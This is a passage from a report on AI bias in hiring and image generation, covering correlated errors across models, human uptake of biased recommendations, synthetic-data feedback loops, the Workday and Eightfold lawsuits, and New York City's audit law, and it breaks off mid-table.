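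### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

An employer that chooses a screener built on a different language model from its competitors' will avoid these problems only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on questions that two models both got wrong. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models choosing at random would give the same wrong answer a third of the time. Pairs drawn from 71 models did so about 60 per cent of the time on average. On a second set, with 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

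Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The newest models in the hiring tests date from 2024, so this pattern suggests that today's stronger models may make even more similar mistakes, but only a new test would show whether they do.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 1 means the errors always rose and fell together.

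That figure may be too high, because a mistake in the human rating can look like an error the models share. If a person rates a résumé too low, every accurate model will appear to have rated it too high. Ratings from several independent people would reduce this problem.

The researchers then simulated firms that all advertise the same job and interview their top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, the share of people with no interview would be

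$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview anywhere. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, and 75 per cent would get nothing. Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but it doesn't come close to independent decisions. As with pymetrics, some of those people were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20 per cent isn't a measure of error.

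A second simulation, in which 60 people competed for 30 jobs, supports part of Hedden and Raghavan's defence. The people who found jobs were happiest with them when all the firms used one model, because the most sought-after applicants could choose among more offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms shared a model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Firms did worse with a single randomly chosen model than with a mix, and they did best with the latest models.

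If models share errors, they may also share biases about race and sex. The human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment differed widely, with about a fifth of the firms responsible for nearly half of the racial gap in callbacks. An applicant who faced bias at one firm might therefore face less at the next. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that a shift to similar language models would replace this uneven pattern with new forms of systemic exclusion. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' name-swap audit leaned towards Black-coded names and women, though usually only slightly, which gives some idea of the direction a shared bias might take.

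Language models could reduce systemic rejection because they can score the same application differently each time, whereas a pymetrics model always gave the same game results the same score. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that the same algorithm could score identical CVs differently on different attempts. An applicant rejected by one employer might therefore get through at the next with the same CV, though only by luck. An auditor could measure how much difference this makes by submitting the same few hundred CVs to several products, several times each, and counting those that no product ever recommends.

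## Whether biased outputs feed back into people and later models

In the cases so far, a model's skew reaches the people who see its pictures or apply for jobs. It could also feed back by changing people's judgements or the data used to train later models. Experiments have tested both routes, but usually one step at a time.

### People who follow biased advice

A recruiter with the final say can overrule a screening tool's biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so for 16 occupations, from construction manager to housekeeper.

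For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Participants got no advice in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set how biased these were. After Wilson and colleagues dropped rounds affected by inattention or by an error in the advice, 1,526 rounds from 528 people remained.

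Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The study measured how often White candidates were the majority:

| Simulated advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
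| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices matched it so closely that the remaining difference could be due to chance. They resisted slightly when the advice was completely one-sided.

These percentages are not selection rates, but they can be converted. If White candidates are the majority 75 per cent of the time, the impact ratio for the other group is

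$$\frac{(0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2)/2}{(0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1)/2} = \frac{0.625}{0.875} \approx 0.71$$

That is below the four-fifths threshold, even though a person made every decision.

The moderate level of bias came from three embedding models. These favoured White candidates much more strongly than most of the newer language models in Gao and colleagues' name-swap audit favoured any group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people follow biased advice than it is of how biased the results would be with a current model.

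Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to choose a White majority for high-paid jobs when the advice favoured only the other group. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could reduce bias by adding implicit association tests, which measure unconscious stereotypes, to hiring training. Participants who first took such a test made choices about 13 per cent less in line with stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

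Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* uses the experiment to warn of feedback loops in hiring. But following biased advice is not yet a feedback loop, because the bias might disappear when the advice stops. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the round without advice always came first and the whole session took about 25 minutes.

### Pictures of financial managers

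In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested what people think after they stop seeing AI output. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, for 100 headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85 of them, although men of all races hold only about 44 per cent of such jobs in the United States.

In each of 100 rounds, 50 participants looked at six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed 100 sets of three generated images of managers, for 1.5 seconds a set, and repeated the first task. Another 50 people viewed abstract patterns instead of the generated images.

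The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent among those who saw the managers, and fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent among the others. The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 13). A follow-up experiment had a similar result.

The participants knew that the pictures showed financial managers, so some may have taken them as a hint about the right answer. A comparison group that saw an evenly mixed set of generated managers would show how much of the change came from the skew. Glickman and Sharot measured the change within the same session and say further research is needed to find out how long it lasts.

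Another experiment reproduced most of a feedback loop. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. A new group then worked alongside the network, and their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50 per cent beforehand to 61 per cent in the last of six blocks. They gave each answer before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they were not simply copying that answer. When other people took the network's place, the bias did not grow.

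The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. It reproduced a 3-point tilt towards "sad" when the researchers gave it correct labels with that tilt, but it answered "sad" every time when they gave it random labels with the same tilt, because the more common answer was the best guess available. The experiment did not complete the feedback loop, since nobody trained a second network on the second group's answers.

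### Attractive generated faces and real applicants

Generated pictures may also change the standard by which people judge others. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, October 2026) audits 27 image generators released since 2022. Its main prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation but never mentioned looks, so the attractiveness of the faces reflected the generators' defaults.

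A group of 550 US adults rated samples of these faces and of photographs of real people on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by between 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 and 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5. The newer GPT Image 2 still scored 1.81 points above the photographs.

The racial comparisons rely on software that predicts attractiveness ratings. White-prompted faces had the highest average score across three such programs, and Black-, Ethiopian- and Nigerian-prompted faces had the three lowest scores in every program. The software could itself favour White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on the photographs. In the main program, which scores from 1 to 5, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 points in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. In a second program, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.74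 on its own scale.

Skin tone alone explains little of this gap. Adjusting for skin lightness, apparent age, facial fat and blur still left a gap of 0.58 for the main program and slightly increased the second program's gap. The scores therefore depended more on the group named in the prompt than on how light the face was. However, the programs agree only moderately with human raters. The main program's correlation with them was 0.48, just short of the 0.50 that the researchers had required in advance.

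Other words in a prompt can also change how attractive the generated faces are. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) found that when they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "intelligent" or "trustworthy" people, the faces tended to resemble the ones it made for "attractive" people. The link was strong for Asian and Black women and inconsistent for White people. A vendor's template that asks for a trustworthy adviser might therefore also change how attractive the adviser looks.

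Alvero and colleagues then ran a hiring simulation with 570 US adults, having registered their main analyses in advance. Each participant rated four candidates as a baseline, then 20 more for a customer service job. Twelve of the 20 had the same real photographs for everyone. The other eight had unedited photographs, retouched versions of those photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. The written qualifications did not vary between groups. These are the results for the twelve identical candidates:

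| Faces on the other eight profiles | Hireability (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) | Sent to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 5.26 | 5.22 | 77.4% |
| Retouched photographs | 5.26 | 5.23 | 78.2% |
| AI-generated faces | 5.07 | 5.00 | 72.5% |

After adjustment for how generously each participant had rated the first four candidates, the generated faces lowered the other candidates' hireability ratings by 0.15 points and their trustworthiness ratings by 0.17. They cut those candidates' odds of an interview by 23 per cent. All three effects were statistically significant. Retouching had no measurable effect. The candidates with generated faces gained 0.16 points on hireability and 0.13 on trustworthiness.

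The comparison with retouching can't show whether it matters that the faces were artificial. The researchers had picked the generated faces for their looks, and earlier raters had given them an average of 5.75, against 2.99 for the unedited photographs. The retouching was mild, designed to raise the main program's score by only 0.127 points. Photographs of equally attractive real people might have had the same effect, since older experiments found that seeing very attractive people makes others look worse. The generated faces also had a different racial mix from the photographs.

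Ordinary generated pictures are less striking than these eight, so their effect may be smaller. The study covered one job and one session, and the effect did not clearly grow as participants saw more generated faces. It is unknown whether a recruiter who sees such faces in advertisements one day judges applicants differently the next. The average drop across the twelve candidates also doesn't show whether darker-skinned applicants lose more than others.

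### How generated data could skew the next model

Developers take much of their training data from the web, which now contains a lot of generated material. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion generated images online. If an image model exaggerates a skew in its training data and a later model trains on the images it generates, the skew can grow.

Suppose 70 per cent of photographs of doctors show men, and every model draws 5 percentage points more men than its training data contain. Each version learns only from pictures published since the last one, a mixture of new photographs and the previous version's output. The share of men among the doctors it draws would then be:

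| Generated share of new data | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 80% |
| 80% | 75% | 79% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 95% |
| 100% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 100% |

New photographs keep pulling the data back towards 70 per cent, so the skew levels off as long as some are added. If the models copied their data exactly, the share would stay at 70 per cent in every row.

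Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit of this kind for data that accumulate from round to round. If each round adds $m$ examples from people and $k$ from the model, and the model's bias exceeds that of its data by at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{total drift} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If 80 per cent of the data are generated, an exaggeration of 5 points can grow at most fivefold, to 25 points. This limit assumes that the exaggeration doesn't get worse as the data grow.

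A collection of pictures can become more skewed even if the model exaggerates nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 engineers, 25 per cent were women, but only 80 of the 830 pictures captioned simply "engineer" showed a woman. A model that copied those captions would draw about 96 women in its next 1,000 pictures of "an engineer". Adding those pictures to the collection would cut the share of women to

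$$\frac{250 + 96}{2000} \approx 0.17$$

The prompt "an engineer" would give the same mix as before, but anyone who used the whole collection, for example to train a different kind of model, would start with a smaller share of women.

### What happens when researchers retrain models

Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on older models by retraining each one on a mix of human examples and its own output. The results depended on the task.

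In the stable case, a model labelled pictures of animals and objects, and half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points.

Gender labels were less stable. In pictures of activities with mostly women, such as cooking, people had labelled about 70 per cent of the figures female. The first model labelled 90 per cent female before any feedback. After sixteen rounds, the share was 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half. Most of the exaggeration therefore came before the feedback, which added 5 to 7 percentage points. Labels for activities with mostly men became more male at the same time.

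Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference with pictures of health workers who could equally well be nurses or doctors. If two thirds of the training examples are nurses, a model that always picks the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". A model that samples its labels will pick "nurse" two thirds of the time and so keep the original proportions.

An experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, partly supports this. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number per passage rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text. Toxic language did not increase under either method.

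Image generators also sample, which should limit how much a skew grows. But for more than half of OpenAI's single-person prompts, 4o produced the same gender in all 20 images. On prompts like these, a generator behaves much like a model that always gives the most likely answer, so its images could increase the skew if they entered later training data.

Later work has directly studied models trained on generated data. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot whose title states its conclusion, "Training on synthetic data amplifies bias".

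A more recent test, reported by Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, gave mixed results. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then repeatedly on biographies it had written itself, with no new human examples. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

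After each round, the researchers had the model identify people's professions from real biographies. They calculated a gap score from the difference in its accuracy for men and women in each profession, where a higher score means more unequal treatment. They also gave it MMLU, a general knowledge test:

| Round of training on its own text | Gap: continued openings | MMLU | Gap: whole biographies | MMLU |
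|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's general abilities collapse. The first round supports this, especially with continued openings, where the gap rose by 2.7 points while the knowledge score barely changed. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed the wider gap.

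The later rounds are harder to interpret. When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting point. By then the model scored about as well as random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80 to 72 per cent. The gap may have narrowed because the model was misidentifying the professions of more people of both sexes, not because it had become fairer.

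The measures of bias also moved in opposite directions. With continued openings, a broader measure of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over the five rounds, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender fell from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent. The model was far smaller than those in commercial products and was trained under conditions that a developer would try to avoid. The results show that retraining can increase bias, but not by how much in current models.

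### Looking for a loop in real products

None of these studies observed a full loop in a product in use. Audits have measured skewed outputs from commercial models, but the evidence that biased outputs change people's judgement and that bias grows through retraining comes from controlled experiments. The studies did not follow participants afterwards to see whether they hired, wrote or took photographs differently, which is how a change in judgement would reach later training data.

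The earlier comparisons of DALL·E 3 with 4o and of four Stable Diffusion generations don't show a steady increase in overall bias either. They can't rule out feedback, because developers change the data, filters and tuning at the same time, so a correction elsewhere could hide a skew from generated data.

A developer could test whether generated pictures pass bias to later models by training two small models on the same web data, but replacing the generated pictures in one set with photographs of the same subjects. The developer would then run the same underspecified prompts on both models. Any difference in their outputs larger than chance would show the effect of the generated pictures.

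The developer would first need to recognise which pictures are generated. Taori and Hashimoto describe an early attempt, in which Google researchers hid marks in their translation system's output so they could avoid training it on its own translations. Such marks help other developers only if they can detect them too.

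## The Workday lawsuit: who answers for a shared tool

US law on job discrimination applies mainly to employers. An applicant rejected by many employers through the same software would normally have to sue each one separately, often without knowing which of them had used it to score applications. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, tests whether applicants can sue the vendor instead. The rulings so far decide only which claims can go ahead, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

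### The complaint

Workday sells personnel software, including a platform that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company on 21 February 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and had been rejected every time. He alleged that one job, at Hewlett Packard, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there, and that he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

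Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and can infer race or age from details such as an applicant's college. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation year of 1995. He also alleges that personality tests on the platform disadvantage people with depression, and that the tools draw on "pymetrics", apparently the game-based scoring that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday told the court that the connector in question only links employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the hearing.

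### When a vendor counts as an employer

Workday first argued that the discrimination statutes don't cover it because it is a software provider. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts, and Mobley filed a fuller one the next month, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a public history of the case. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting his claims against Workday.

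In July 2024 Lin let part of the case proceed. Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an indirect employer. Lin rejected the employment agency theory because such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the openings himself. She accepted the agent theory, so she didn't need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In Lin's reading, a vendor becomes an agent when employers hand it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants.

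She contrasted this with an employer that sorts its workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40. The maker of the spreadsheet program isn't an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using it wouldn't know, so they couldn't be guilty of intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable.

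The same test would probably not apply to a developer whose general-purpose model runs inside a screening product, because employers have delegated nothing to that developer. The Workday rulings don't address this.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. To win on the remaining theory, disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

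### What a hundred rejections can prove

Judge Lin called Workday the "common denominator" of Mobley's rejections. She compared them to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him. That was enough at a stage when she had to assume his factual allegations were true.

As statistical evidence, it is weaker. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, as Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had the same chance, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

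$$(1-0.076)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

But applicants' chances differ. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of success each time would fail 100 times in a row about 13 per cent of the time, and with so many applicants, this would happen to many people even if the software were fair. To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need to compare groups, for example the success rates of older and younger people who applied for the same jobs.

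### One defendant and one common practice

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this first stage a "low bar", and Workday could challenge the decision once both sides had gathered more evidence.

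The shared tool makes a joint case possible. Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, so the question of whether it disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for everyone in the group. An applicant suing alone over one lost job would have to pay experts to work out how the software behaves.

Workday objected that its customers can turn the AI features off and that any effect would vary from employer to employer. Lin replied that the group already excludes people whom the AI never assessed. Some variation is also normal in large cases of this kind. In a lawsuit over promotions at Costco, the court accepted nationwide statistics even though Costco argued that some regions showed no discrimination.

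That approach helps plaintiffs bring a case, but it may not help them locate the harm. Statistics pooled across all of Workday's customers could hide serious gaps in individual positions, as the pooled figures for pymetrics did. With millions of applications, even a trivial gap could also be statistically significant.

The members of the collective don't have to show that they were qualified for the jobs. Lin held that having to compete on unequal terms is enough of an injury for them to seek an order changing the software, though claims for money might require individual proof.

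Workday's more basic objection to the age claim is that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have taken that view. Lin disagreed, but the question could return on appeal.

Workday warned that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in the period. That figure includes rejections recruiters made without using the AI. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and deferred Workday's argument that HiredScore used different algorithms. More than 15,000 people eventually joined.

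### The June 2026 ruling

Workday next argued that it made no sense to apply California's anti-discrimination law to a Texan seeking work in Texas from a Texas employer. At a hearing in June 2026, Lin called this position "odd" and said it would perversely expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

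On 22 June Lin let the California claims proceed. The plaintiffs had rewritten their complaint to allege that Workday designs, trains and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, she also held that under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, even where the employer would not be.

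Lin also allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that the software can treat gaps in employment as signs of illness. Workday had argued only that it was too late to add this theory, so the ruling is little evidence of how strong the claim is. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes she had permitted. Claims remain on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

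### Workday's defence and what is still unknown

"Workday's AI recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else," a Workday spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The company says that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. The tools could still have a disparate impact, because qualifications can indicate those traits. College affiliations, for example, influenced the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested.

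The case now concerns three features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists from Workday's latest filings:

- Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting. It reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might want to consider.

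Workday says two different companies built these features and trained them on different data. The plaintiffs allege that the training used information about employers' existing workforces, which could lead the software to favor applicants who resemble current employees. Workday disputes this.

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 order identifies any of the tools as a generative model. A language model could match skills, but so could older machine learning. The lawsuit is therefore evidence about how the law treats a shared tool, but not yet about the defaults of generative models.

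The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said there is no evidence, for most of the 15,000 people who joined, that its AI assessed them. Workday also said the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the case data don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

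If Workday has described the evidence correctly, the age claim lacks the comparison it most needs. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less persuasive, because people join such a case after employers reject them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success at the same employers before and after those employers enabled a feature. Graduation years could stand in for age, as Lin has suggested for identifying members of the collective.

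Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The Eightfold suit: a score as a consumer report

In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, the screening vendor that employed Anzenberg and colleagues, on a different legal theory. They argue that its applicant scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law that covers credit files and background checks. They allege that Eightfold compiles information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5 without their knowledge. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates share or customers provide.

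If the theory succeeds, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report and get their written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to give them a copy and an explanation of their rights. Applicants could also ask Eightfold for its file on them and dispute mistakes, which the company would normally have to investigate within 30 days.

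None of this requires proof that a group did worse, nor would it stop a vendor from scoring a group lower. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date, but it is harder to show that a low score based on correct facts is a mistake. One person's score can't reveal a disparity, though researchers could look for one if thousands of applicants shared their scores.

Workday's main defence is that it only supplies information and leaves the decision to employers. That defence might not work well against this theory, because a credit bureau does something similar.

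### Federal retreat and state law

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when federal policy favoured disparate-impact claims. In an April 2025 order, the president told agencies to give such claims low priority, and the EEOC later told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in a memo of 9 June 2026, calling the EEOC's hiring guidelines unconstitutional.

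The memo guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, and Lin let most of the Workday case continue 13 days later. The age claim also rests on a different statute from the one the memo discusses. If federal courts adopted the memo's view, the California claims would matter more, because they don't depend on federal law.

Some states have moved the other way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026. California rules in force since October 2025 allow a court to consider whether a company tested its software for bias, what it found and how it responded.

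### Does a vendor have reason to look?

The agency theory gives a vendor a strong reason to audit before release. A gap the vendor misses could lead to one lawsuit on behalf of applicants to hundreds of employers, instead of scattered claims against its customers. Customers may also press for tests, since they remain liable themselves. Duane Morris advises employers to find out whether a vendor regularly audits outcomes, and to review their contracts for audit rights and terms on who pays if something goes wrong.

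But an audit also creates internal documents that plaintiffs can demand. A test showing that older applicants scored lower would give Mobley's side evidence of a disparity it has apparently not yet measured. A vendor that never collects ages has no such document to hand over. Vendors therefore have reason to fear audits, although Lin's dismissal of the intent claims limits the risk somewhat, since knowing about a gap doesn't by itself prove intentional discrimination.

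If a vendor's lawyers commission the audit, the results may stay confidential, but the vendor generally can't rely on them in court without disclosing them to the other side. Workday has said publicly that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). If it makes the same argument at trial, the plaintiffs will want to see the tests.

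The incentive to audit may depend most on what happens after an audit finds a problem. Under rules like California's, a vendor that found a gap could show a judge that it fixed the problem and tested again, but if it released the product anyway, it would be worse off than if it had never done the audit. With federal agencies less likely to investigate, a vendor that expects few private lawsuits could decide that skipping the audit costs less, unless a law requires one.

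## New York City's required audits and the laws that followed

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial products.

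### Which tools, and which ratios

The city's enforcement agency set the details in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a prediction or classification of a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A language model that grades résumés would probably qualify. But the employer must also rely on the result in one of these ways:

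- It considers nothing else.
- It gives the result more weight than any other single criterion.
- It lets the result overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can therefore fall outside the law. This gap is large if recruiters behave like the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, who largely followed biased recommendations even though they made the final decision.

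The rules also exempt software that only translates or transcribes, such as a program that turns a video interview into text, from audits. But Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Errors in the transcript could lower the score that another program gives it.

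The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city doesn't license auditors. A vendor may hire the auditor and collect its customers' data, but the employer is legally responsible for the audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

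If the tool selects or sorts candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median for the whole sample:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group scoring above the median}}{\text{same share for the highest-scoring group}}$$

The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Before using the tool, the employer must publish the ratios on its website, along with the size of each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

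Applicants who live in the city must also get at least 10 business days' notice. The rules require employers to explain how to request an alternative process but not to provide one, though DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for its audits. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the ratio between the two groups' rates is 0.33. The employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although general discrimination law might still apply.

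The share of each group scoring above the median is a poor guide to disparities when an employer interviews only a few applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 per cent of one group and 46 per cent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth of all applicants could publish that ratio, even though it would interview about 11.7 per cent of the first group and 8.3 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.70.

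An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the summary explains why and gives the group's numbers. In another of the city's examples, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to such a group. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Omitting such an unstable figure is reasonable, but the group could then have no published ratio year after year.

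### When test data can replace real applicants

The audit normally uses historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' records. Once it has used the tool, it can rely on an audit that includes other employers' records only if it contributed its own.

If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, which the rules define as anything that isn't historical data. In the city's example, an employment agency with only six months of records can combine them with other users' records or rely on test data. An employer with three years of adequate records can't use test data.

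A new product has no users, so its first audit has to use test data. This audit is the law's closest equivalent to testing before release, but it is also where the law requires least. The department has set no standard for test data or for what counts as statistically significant. An auditor could run thousands of paired résumés, as Gao and colleagues did, or a much smaller set. The published summary only has to describe where the data came from and explain why the auditor didn't use historical data.

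Auditors also aren't allowed to infer applicants' race or sex. This avoids mislabelling people, but it can exclude most of the records from an audit. At pymetrics, about 60 per cent of applicants hadn't stated their race.

### What a good ratio can hide

Suppose the hospital group from the earlier example uses one résumé screener for two posts. It shows each advertisement to 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with these invented results:

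| Post | Men: applied | Men: passed | Women: applied | Women: passed | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 300 | 180 (60%) | 200 | 84 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Receptionist | 200 | 84 (42%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 1.43 |
| Both | 500 | 264 (53%) | 500 | 264 (53%) | 1.00 |

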